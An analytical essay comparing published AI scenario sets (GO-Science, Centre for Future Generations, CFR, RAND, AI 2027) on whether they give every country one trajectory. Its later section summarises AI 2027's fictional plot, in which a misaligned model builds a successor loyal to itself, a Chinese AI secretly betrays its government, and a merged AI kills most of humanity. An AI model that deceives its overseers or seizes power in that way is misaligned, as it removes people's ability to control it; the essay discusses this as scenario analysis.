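# Do AI scenarios assume the whole world follows one path?

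## What does it mean for an AI scenario to assume one global trajectory?

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how that would affect work, security and government. Governments, think tanks and independent researchers write these scenarios, often several at a time, so that policymakers can test a plan against more than one future. Scenario writers have to simplify, and one way is to assume that the whole world follows the same path, so that AI progress slows everywhere, or firms everywhere hand over most of their office work, or all governments leave developers alone. In reality, countries differ in their AI laws, their computing hardware and how much their people use AI. These differences matter little for some purposes, but for others they change what a government should conclude from the scenario.

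A trajectory here means how AI capability, access, use, rules and effects change over time. A scenario assumes one global trajectory when it uses a single trajectory to represent every country.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecaster estimates what will happen, or when, and ideally attaches a probability. The usual methods for AI are expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from growth in computing power, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. One large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than the date from a survey the year before.

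A scenario exercise is a structured description of one or more plausible futures, used to test plans rather than to predict. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's handbook for officials, most forecasting models extend past trends. An analyst can vary assumptions, such as economic growth, but the model keeps a fixed picture of how the whole system works, so it becomes less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Scenario writers instead ask what happens if the system itself changes. They expect parts of several scenarios to come true, but no single scenario to come true in full.

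The two methods work together. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contains a similar argument about AI emergencies: a government cannot plan only for the most likely forecast and has to carry the whole spread of scenarios. That is a spread across possible worlds. Whether there should also be a spread across countries inside each world is a separate choice, and authors can make it without noticing. (Sarma and colleagues made it openly: they left the relative capabilities of different nations outside the scope of their review.)

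### The main forms of scenario exercise

Many exercises start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that the participants judge both important and hard to foresee. Each one becomes an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes. Some exercises then score every scenario on each axis. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

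A single answer for the whole world is tempting partly because separate answers for each country greatly increase the number of combinations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded the sets it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types, a procedure known as morphological analysis. If each of four countries had its own answer to every question, there would be 2^36 sets, almost 69 billion, though nobody would need to consider them all.

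A small set of scenarios can be built from a two-by-two grid, in which writers cross two axes and describe the world in each corner. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* includes a sample grid. One axis runs from the UK as a leader in innovation to the UK as a follower, and the other runs from closed nations to open ones. The first axis describes a single country and the second describes all of them, but the method doesn't require writers to say which kind of axis they are using.

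Other scenarios, such as *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, tell a single detailed story with dates and actors. Because a story needs a setting, it can easily be specific about one country and vague about the rest.

In a role-played game, participants play different groups. GO-Science's simple version starts with an existing scenario. The organisers assign roles and aims, each group judges the scenario from its own position and decides how to respond, and everyone then draws up policy recommendations. Defence ministries use a more advanced form, the wargame. If the roles are governments, their countries can follow different paths during the game even when they all start from the same scenario.

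### What can differ between countries

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make and enforce AI rules, such as the US, China, the EU or the UK. One jurisdiction can be inside another. California, for example, is part of the US but has its own AI statute. A regime is the combination of rules, model access, compute and level of AI use in one jurisdiction at one time. A mixed-regime world is one where major jurisdictions are in different regimes at the same time. A middle power is a country or bloc other than the US and China that has some AI capacity or leverage.

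Access to models depends a good deal on the kind of model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers who need a firm line sometimes use the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a definition based on capability with no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. The moving definition suits scenarios better, because a model that meets a fixed threshold today may be ordinary by the year the scenario ends.

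An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from full open source, since most developers who publish the weights withhold the training data and the training process. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. After release, organisations in any country can adapt the model and deploy it on their own terms, even if the government of the country where it was built would now prefer otherwise. This is an example of a spillover, an effect that a decision in one jurisdiction has on AI in another.

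Running the largest models still takes AI compute, the processing power and infrastructure needed to develop and run AI systems. A jurisdiction's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that it hosts or that its firms own. An American company's data centre in the Gulf would add to the American share in a count by owner and to a Gulf state's share in a count by location. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the US share at 75% and China's at 15% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers.

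### One sentence in four places

Suppose a scenario contains the sentence "by 2030 AI does most office work". The details below are invented.

In the US, insurers and law firms run closed frontier models and have stopped hiring clerks. Chinese offices have automated just as much, but with domestic open-weight models and under different rules about what the models may output. Firms in the EU can buy the same models as American firms, but the law requires an employee to check and sign each decision about a customer, so AI drafts most documents while people still do much of the work. In Kenya, few employers pay for AI, and people do most of the office work. But a call centre in Nairobi has lost its largest client, an American retailer that now uses AI to answer its calls.

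The sentence is true of the US and China, although the two countries are in different regimes. In the EU, it depends on what "does" means. It is false in Kenya, although American automation has already eliminated Kenyan jobs. It might still be true of the world total if enough of the world's office work is in the US and China. A Kenyan labour ministry that assumed the sentence applied to Kenya would prepare for automation inside Kenyan firms and miss the loss of foreign contracts.

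### Four treatments of the world in a scenario set

A world-level value is one setting of a variable for the whole world, and a jurisdiction-level value is a setting for one jurisdiction. The table shows both for AI's share of office work in 2030, again with invented settings.

| Treatment | What the authors write |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Scenario A: high everywhere. Scenario B: low everywhere. |
| Fragmentation as one scenario | Scenario A: high everywhere. Scenario B: low everywhere. Scenario C: the world splits into blocs. |
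| One country as stand-in | Scenario A: high in American offices. Scenario B: low in American offices. The authors give no setting for anywhere else. |
| By jurisdiction | Scenario A: high in the US and China, medium in the EU, low in Kenya. Scenario B: high in China, low in the other three. |

When fragmentation is one scenario among several, countries can diverge only in that scenario. A planner who finds a different scenario more likely is still assuming that all countries follow the same path. The fragmentation scenario may also describe only relations between countries, such as trade barriers and rival technical standards, and leave out how much AI each bloc uses.

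The stand-in treatment is the hardest to spot because the assumption is unstated. A scenario about the US is fine if it is presented as one, but it becomes an assumption about the world when its authors or readers draw conclusions about other countries from it.

Authors assume one global trajectory for a variable when they give it a single value for every country, or use one country's value for the others. Authors who treat the variable by jurisdiction may still decide that the US and China will have the same level of use, provided that they have considered each. Those who put fragmentation in a separate scenario still assume one trajectory in all their other scenarios.

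The author of a scenario can cite a global average without assuming that it describes any particular country. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimated from Microsoft's usage data that 15% of working-age people worldwide use AI, compared with 59% in both the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Citing the 15% becomes a problem when the author bases a later step in the scenario, such as a fall in employment, on the assumption that it holds in every country.

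### Countries that are late and countries that are going elsewhere

Two countries can differ because one is behind the other on the same path, or because they are on different paths. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) calls these differences "multi-speed" and "multi-path" and argues that differences between institutions produce both. The distinction can be made exact for a single variable, such as office use of AI. Kenya lags the US by five years if its use in any year equals American use five years earlier. If no delay makes the two curves match, the countries are on different paths. In the invented example, Kenya might reach the American level of 2030 in 2035, but the EU would not reach it as long as its signature rule stood.

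The difference matters to a planner because a country that is merely late can watch the leader and see roughly what is coming.

The size of a gap between countries does not show whether they are on different paths or on the same path at different times. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) refers to a persistent and widening gap in adoption between the Global North and the Global South. This may suggest different paths, but a lag alone can also produce a widening gap while adoption in the leading country is rising steeply. Suppose that use in a leading country goes through 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 70 and 75% at two-year intervals, and that a second country follows exactly two years behind. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, stays there for a while and then shrinks back to 5.

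Better evidence would show that the mechanism for catching up is missing. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) offers some evidence of this for languages. It estimates how many people had at least one ready-to-use conversational model in their language between 2020 and 2024. The paper attributes a language's inclusion to industrial priorities and the amount of web data available, which means that well-covered languages gain most. It finds no equitable catch-up in the later slowdown. If this is right, we can't assume that speakers of a neglected language will get the same coverage later.

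Countries may also use AI in different ways. Anthropic (2025) found that people in countries with low use of its Claude models per head were more likely to delegate complete tasks, while people in high-use countries worked back and forth with the model more. The pattern held after the company adjusted for the mix of tasks. The countries seem to be on different paths, but low-use countries could also be at an earlier stage of the same path, since early users everywhere may begin by delegating. Comparing countries at a single date cannot separate the two explanations. American data from when American use was equally low would help.

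Even if one country follows another exactly on one variable, only years later, other conditions will differ. If Kenyan offices reach in 2035 the level of automation that American offices reach in 2030, they will do so with the models and prices of 2035, in a world economy that American automation has already changed.

### One path for some variables and several for others

The best AI model in existence at any moment is by definition the same for the whole world, wherever its developers are, so a scenario can correctly give it a single global value. The best model that a Kenyan firm can lawfully buy is a separate variable, which can fall short of the world's best because a developer holds a model back or a government blocks its export. An open-weight release narrows such differences in access, but Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still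 takes substantial compute and technical expertise.

Use at work is even further from the frontier. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society, each with its own timeline. The survey behind the 2047 date also asked about the full automation of labour, which requires firms to deploy AI as well as developers to build it. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later. Both dates are from 2023 and now look outdated, and Sarma and colleagues warn that wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, a gap that large leaves plenty of time for countries to diverge between a system's invention and its everyday use. Benefits can diverge again after that. The United Nations panel found that access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills, workflows and institutions, which are unequally distributed.

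A scenario can therefore use one value for the whole world in some places and separate values for different regions in others. The sentence about office work might become: "By 2030 the best models can do most office work. They do that work in the US and China, draft it for people to approve in the EU, and do little of it in Kenya, though foreign clients have begun to cancel contracts there." The single worldwide value does no harm in the first half, which only describes what the best models can do.

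## Do published scenario sets give the whole world one value?

Most published scenario sets give the whole world one value on each axis. The axes are critical uncertainties that apply to everyone, such as how fast AI improves. The narratives, however, describe the United States, China and the European Union taking quite different paths. Someone who reads only the summary chart therefore sees a more uniform world than someone who reads the full text, and an official who is short of time will probably read only the chart.

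### Six scores for each British scenario

GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry, and hopes all government departments will plan from the same five scenarios. The report scores the scenarios on six critical uncertainties. Capability is how good the most advanced general-purpose systems become. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how open-weight models compare with closed ones, and what AI costs. Security covers whether systems stay under human control and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit them. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they allow it. Labour displacement is high if AI mostly replaces workers and low if it mostly complements them. The sixth uncertainty is global cooperation.

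The method dates from 2023, when the team made a first version with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by comparing the outcomes in pairs, a technique called morphological analysis, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

Checking pairs of outcomes for consistency works well for a single country, but it can go wrong for a world of several. A ban on powerful open-weight models and a flourishing open-weight industry look incoherent together in one country, but they are compatible if the ban is American and the industry is Chinese. An analyst who treats the world as a single country when checking pairs may discard futures that are coherent.

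For the 2026 version, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, because how many people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs. It also replaced one scenario with a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. In the scores below, 5 on security means that AI is safest.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
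|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.) AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues at roughly its recent pace in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones in Open Frontier but not in Slow Burn. The main difference between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is that AI works alongside people in the first and takes over their jobs in the second.

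### Which scores can describe the whole world

A single value for the whole world works for frontier capability, the number of companies and countries at the frontier, and the general state of cooperation between governments. But these values don't show who is involved. Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), share safety standards for the most capable systems. Compliance outside that group is partial. The same 5 applies to a government that never joined, even though it has no say over the standards.

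The distribution score also combines a global fact with a local one, because it includes access. In Take-Off, only the American government has the leading systems at first. The other Five Eyes governments get limited access several months later, and the public gets the systems several months after that. So the British government gets early access to a model that the French government may have to wait for, yet both countries score 2.

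Security depends partly on the model and partly on the country. Two countries that run the same model face the same hidden flaws, but only one may have well-defended hospitals and power grids. Adoption and labour displacement vary even more, because they depend on local wages, employment law, public opinion and the mix of industries. A worldwide value of 3 for adoption could mean moderate use everywhere, or heavy use in some countries and light use in others. The two cases would call for different policies on trade and aid.

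Some countries may not fit on the scale. GO-Science sets the ends of each axis at the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means that people and businesses use AI regularly, though mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy. That minimum is sensible for Britain, where about one in four firms already use AI, but a poor fit for a country where few employers pay for AI, like Kenya in the earlier example. Microsoft estimates worldwide use at 15%, so many countries could still be below 1 in 2030.

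It is also unclear which countries' jobs the displacement score covers. GO-Science says the scenarios are global in scope but focus on what AI would mean for the UK. In Transformation Economy, unemployment rises to recession levels and growth suffers, partly because profits flow to AI companies overseas. This can hardly describe the country that receives the profits. The 4 for displacement seems to be a score for the UK, or at best for countries that import their AI. It appears in the same row as a capability score for the whole world, so one country is standing in for the rest, in the sense described in the previous section.

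The same question applies to the set's economic assumptions. In Slow Burn, AI spreads at the pace of electrification in the early 20th century. In Open Frontier it spreads at the pace of the internet in the early 21st century, and in Augmented Growth at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s. These technologies spread at different speeds in different countries, so each comparison gives a definite pace only for a particular country.

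### What the narratives add

The text of the British scenarios is much less uniform than the scores. In Open Frontier, Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe by 2030, and China sets the technical standards in most regions. The world has largely split into an American and a Chinese sphere, and Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese models. The scenario gets the top score for distribution because many companies compete and prices are low, but much of the world ends up relying on Chinese infrastructure instead of American.

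Transformation Economy has the highest adoption score of the five scenarios, yet some nations in it adopt AI faster than others, which causes large and sudden shifts in economic power between them. In Take-Off, the US has merged its leading companies into a public-private partnership while China has nationalised its whole AI sector, so the two countries are in different regimes. GO-Science lists uneven adoption among its key findings for every scenario.

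The document acknowledges that countries will differ, but it gives a fair amount of detail about the US and China and rather less about anywhere else. For example, readers couldn't work out from it how much AI Indian firms use in 2030 or what rules Brazil has.

A single country could also end up with a combination of scores that none of the five scenarios covers. Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, and every published scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. In its list of limitations, GO-Science acknowledges that it assumed better AI generally leads to more use, and that restricted access, law or culture could prevent this. The assumption seems fair to me for the world as a whole in any scenario that needs to be brief.

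A country with strict rules, or one that foreign developers have cut off, could easily see rapid AI progress abroad and little AI use at home. To represent this, its officials would have to combine the capability of Take-Off with the adoption of Slow Burn themselves. GO-Science allows such combinations, since it expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios.

The scenarios have other limitations that apply to every country. The authors give no probabilities, and they warn that shortages of computing power, data and energy could restrict AI use more than the scenarios suggest. They discuss loneliness, job quality and other social effects only briefly.

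They also leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see how it performs. That is a good reason, but it produces an odd world in which the US restricts access, China nationalises companies and the UK does nothing. How much AI British firms use in 2030 will depend partly on British rules, so an official who adds a policy may need to change the adoption score too.

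In an annex, GO-Science assumes that the UK keeps its access to the models in the scenarios with higher adoption and displacement. This assumption matters more for the UK than most of the scores. Access is a jurisdiction-level value, but these scenarios give it only one setting for the UK. In the Transformation Economy narrative, continued access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment, but none of the five scenarios shows the UK without them.

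The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set. It assumed high capability and worked with three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It redefined the other uncertainties for British health and care. For example, adoption became how deeply AI is integrated into that system, and global cooperation became whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. In effect, the department kept the world-level value for frontier capability and replaced several of the others with British ones.

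### Ten endings from a European think tank

The five futures in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also start from two world-level variables. The first is how fast AI progresses. Either AI automates its own research and capabilities grow rapidly, or progress levels off and developers turn to narrower products. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced development or several compete. The futures are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

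The second variable does not specify where developers are based. A single dominant developer in California would count as just as centralised as one in Hangzhou, though a European government would have to deal with a different foreign power in each case. The narratives do name places, and they go further than the British ones in giving countries separate rules and access.

Big AI is the best example of regions following different paths. By early 2027 American companies are well ahead, Chinese firms are more than a year behind because of US export controls on chips, and Europe is struggling to build data centres. In the first ending, the US bans the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU requires open weights for any model developed with public money. One large American company leaves the EU and four stay. By then a European developer has a competitive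 model, so the departure does limited damage.

The second ending begins with a similar American rule, but this one is written to apply abroad and bars cloud companies from hosting the training of large open-weight models. Two American companies suspend their European operations. The remaining three use Europe's dependence on them to lobby for weaker regulation, and when Brussels refuses, they begin to pause their services. The American economy grows faster while Europe scrambles to keep essential digital services running.

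This scenario describes a mixed-regime world, though it doesn't use the term. The frontier is the same for everyone, but Europeans are losing access to it while Americans still have it. GO-Science assumes that a similar event won't happen to the UK. A British planner could use the scenario to stress-test Transformation Economy, where two American companies have nearly the whole market.

Other endings divide the world differently. In one ending of Arms race, the US and China agree to limit military AI but can't verify each other's compliance, so the EU helps run inspections. The EU then argues that inspectors need advanced AI of their own to understand what they are inspecting, and the world settles into three blocs. In Take-off, the EU moves towards China and treats open-weight models more leniently than closed American ones.

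Countries sometimes converge too. In the second ending of Plateau, a wave of AI-driven cybercrime leads the US, the EU and China to pass matching bans on the open release of large models. Plateau explains how each of them arrived at its ban, so it doesn't simply assume that they all follow one path.

They are much vaguer about adoption. The first ending of Big AI mentions that adoption varies widely between countries, but not where it is high or low. The Centre for Future Generations' numbers for its scenarios cover training compute and the automation of AI research, both only at the frontier. Poorer countries mostly appear as a group. In Take-off, software companies in less wealthy regions can't afford the best AI agents, and many regions can't afford large-scale AI-powered cyber defence. A single score would miss this difference in security between countries, but a Kenyan ministry would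 still have to guess which group Kenya was in.

### A survey about fragmentation

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses a similar pair of axes in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026). It surveyed more than 350 people with knowledge of foreign policy, AI, security or law. They used two sliders, each from 0 to 100, to predict how concentrated frontier AI capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be.

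Respondents expected little coherence. The mean score was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80% chose a number below 50. On capability, they split into two groups: about 46% expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, and 54% expected dozens of states and other organisations to be able to. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a future that few of them expect. The think tank suggests that the two groups may disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power, or may just define diffusion differently.

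The governance result is a reason to doubt any scenario set that assumes one set of AI rules for the whole world. But it is only the opinion of people who expressed low confidence in their own forecasts, and they may be especially alert to rivalry between states because they were chosen for their knowledge of foreign policy.

The sliders measure how fragmented the world will be, but not which countries will be in which group. Three different versions of 2035 could each score about 30 for coherence. In the first, the US and the EU share one set of rules and China has another. In the second, the US and China have signed a treaty that no other country has joined. In the third, every large country has its own law and recognises no one else's. A Brazilian software exporter would face two sets of rules in the first version and perhaps dozens in the third, while in the second its government would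 be outside the treaty.

The second version is plausible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, respondents see an agreement between the US and China as the most likely route to binding rules, although it would leave out most of the world.

Another problem with the capability slider is that actors aren't countries. Three companies in San Francisco would count as three actors, and so would one company each in the US, China and France. Every other government would depend on the US in the first case but would have a choice in the second.

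Respondents also judged how particular events would change their estimates. More than 65% thought a coalition of poorer countries to share computing power would spread frontier capabilities, and 53% thought a conflict between the US and China would concentrate them. These answers show which way experts expect the world to move, but a writer using them in a scenario for Indonesia, for example, would still have to decide whether Indonesia was in the coalition.

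One survey question comes closer to identifying winners. 68% of respondents said productivity gains will go mainly to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. Even this answer combines two different outcomes. Germany, as an advanced economy, might benefit from the first outcome but do badly if the gains go to a few private actors.

### Scenarios about who gains power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between countries on one of its two axes. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The report combines two types of development, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: AGI empowers the US, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The team tested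 and revised the resulting eight scenarios through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

In "The New '90s", for example, centralised development strengthens the US, and in "Authoritarian Advantage" it strengthens China. Both scenarios would sit at the same point on a scale of concentration, so the second axis shows which country gains power, which the survey's sliders don't. But it does so from an American point of view. It has no position for India or Germany, whose outcomes depend on which side they have joined and on what terms. The axis also measures only power, and China could gain ground on the US while both countries use AI to the same extent at work, or while their rules grow more alike.

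Pavel and colleagues chose extreme outcomes over likely ones and don't claim to cover every future. They also note that they mainly interviewed AI experts, whose focus on the technology may have shaped the scenarios. That could matter here because people who think mostly about building AGI have less reason to ask how hospitals in different countries would use it.

*AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full day of discussion in spring 2025, hosted by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. It calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments in general act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. What a government can do, however, depends on the country. The US government can regulate the companies that train most frontier models, while the Canadian government has to rely on persuasion or preparation.

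### Starting from three countries' separate paths

Researchers can also describe the jurisdictions before writing the scenarios. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* describes a 2026 study of this kind by Lin Jingyu, Hua Pei and Ying Guang-Guo of South China Normal University. They compared American, Chinese and European policy documents with benchmark scores for 13 AI models, data on chip supply, patents and nearly 500,000 research papers.

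Lin and colleagues describe quite distinct approaches in the United States, China and the EU. American companies concentrate on large general-purpose models and have plenty of venture capital and control over chip design. China concentrates on deployment, and its "AI Plus" policy aims for 70% adoption in manufacturing by 2027. The EU puts more emphasis on regulation and safeguards, and a Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Lin and colleagues argue that these differences will last because they are hard to reverse. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and a research culture takes decades.

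The evidence for separate paths is stronger for chips, regulation and deployment than for model ability. On the study's combined benchmark, GPT-4 scores 95, Claude 3 scores 94, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scores 90 and the French model Mistral Large 2 scores 89. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that developers in the three places were building models with broadly similar abilities, though all four models are now well out of date.

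The researchers use these profiles to derive three scenarios for the next five years. In the first, the three systems become incompatible, at great cost to any organisation that works in all of them. In the second, the three powers compete but agree on technical standards in a few areas, such as safety research. In the third, a serious accident or a geopolitical crisis forces them to coordinate in a hurry.

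The US, the EU and China each have their own profile, but the scenarios differ mainly in how much the three coordinate, which is again a single value for the whole world. No scenario has the EU adopting American rules while China goes its own way, or China meeting its adoption target while the US stalls. Countries outside the three have no profile.

### How the sets compare

The sets tend to use world-level axes, but this is weak evidence that such axes are the right ones, because the projects overlap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience contributed to both the British scenarios and those of the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of its methods that its team also took ideas from earlier scenario work at RAND.

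| Set | One value for the world | Differences between countries | Closest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | All six scores | Narratives cover the US, China and the UK, and a few other groups of countries | Uniform scores, with the UK as stand-in for some effects |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed and concentration of development | Narratives give the US, China and the EU separate rules and access | By jurisdiction for three powers, vague for the rest |
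| Council on Foreign Relations | Concentration of capability, coherence of governance | The sliders measure the degree of fragmentation and name no countries | Fragmentation as an axis |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised development | The outcome axis shows whether the US or its adversaries gain power | By jurisdiction, for power only |
| Lin and colleagues, as described by ScienceBlog | Degree of coordination | The US, China and the EU have separate starting profiles | By jurisdiction at the start, then fragmentation as one scenario |

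## Do the best-known narrative scenarios let countries diverge?

A story needs no axes or scores, so it can send each country in a different direction. *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031*, two of the most widely discussed AI scenarios, both do this, but only for a few places. In *AI 2027*, the US and China have different rules, hardware and models for several years, until everyone has the same outcome in 2030. *Europe 2031* describes a widening gap between Europe and the US, but it includes only one, fast path for AI progress.

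### The US and China in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake people at every mental task. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions have read the story, including US Vice President JD Vance. Two companies and two governments make nearly all the decisions in it. The companies, both fictional, are the American OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent.

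In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. American export controls force it to rely on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese government then starts to nationalise AI research and sends over 80% of new chips to one site at a nuclear power plant. The American government considers nationalising OpenBrain too, but settles for stricter security terms in a defence contract. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that OpenBrain has decided not to release.

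By August 2027 the two countries are clearly in different regimes:

| | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute | 70%, including OpenBrain's 20% | 10% |
| Control of development | Competing private companies, the leader under a defence contract | One state-led project with almost all the country's compute |
| Position at the frontier | OpenBrain leads with Agent-3 | Two months behind, using an improved copy of Agent-2 |
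| How much AI speeds up AI research | 25 times | 10 times |

These shares leave 20% of the world's compute outside both countries. That is twice as much as China has, yet no government or company in the story does anything important with it. It is presumably spread among many owners, whereas China has pooled its share. The story doesn't explore what would happen if some middle powers pooled theirs.

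### Other countries in *AI 2027*

America's allies mostly learn about OpenBrain's best models late. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deploying them externally, so the UK knows nothing about the models that OpenBrain uses only internally. The EU doesn't know about them either, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. In August 2027 the White House gives the other Five Eyes governments limited access to Agent-3, mainly to build goodwill in case of a conflict. Two months later a leak reveals how far behind the allies are. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but OpenBrain continues its work.

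Access to models varies by country, which the scenario plausibly explains by a loophole in the definition of deployment. It covers the use of AI abroad in much less detail. In October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point over the year. These seem to be American figures, because the surrounding scenes are about Congress and American voters. The scenario omits job losses among German or Indian office workers, and uses American work and public opinion to represent the world's.

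### One committee, two endings

The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company executives and American officials must decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain, and which wins the American government's trust. China's AI is also misaligned. In 2029 the two systems arrange what looks like a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AIs with a shared one called Consensus-1. It inherits both systems' goals. Robot factories spread around the world, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

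In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. To protect the American lead, the President merges the five next-largest US projects into OpenBrain, which raises its compute share from 20% to 50%. DeepCent doesn't slow down in the same way because it is afraid of falling further behind.

The two countries therefore diverge on the variable that matters most in the story, whether their AI does what they want. The American system is aligned by 2028 and the Chinese one isn't. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives each scenario a single security score, so it couldn't show this difference. The difference decides the outcome of *AI 2027*, because the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government for a share of the resources in space. China has a bloodless coup in 2030 and then elections, and countries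 join a world government that the US controls behind United Nations branding.

Both endings of AI 2027 settle the fate of everyone on Earth. Kokotajlo and colleagues reach this conclusion by claiming that AI will go from automating research to far exceeding human ability within about a year, and that such a system, or whoever controls it, can impose its will anywhere. Someone who rejects either claim has no reason to expect the same ending in every country.

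The endings are also of limited use to most governments for planning, because the outcome depends on one vote in an American committee. An Indian minister could learn from the story that India might be shut out, but would find no Indian decision that changes the result. In the slowdown ending, European leaders call for their own AI effort, but their capabilities remain too weak to affect the outcome. The story covers the Middle East, Africa and South America in a single sentence about their growing irrelevance.

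### Do other countries stand still?

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the race ending. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts his essay and answers it passage by passage. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he leaves the timing aside and objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the same story, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he doubts that people with such medicine would be easy to wipe out with a virus.

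He roughly estimates that better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Combined, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. He also expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to use AI to find bugs before they release their code.

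These defences could protect a whole population only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

The first two conditions depend on how much countries differ. If every police force bought its AI from one American company, a single hidden flaw could disable them all, but an attacker would have to defeat France, Japan and Brazil separately if each ran its own system. Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous for one developer to get far ahead, and values the spread of technology as a way to keep a balance of power. He still favours slowing down the most advanced AI.

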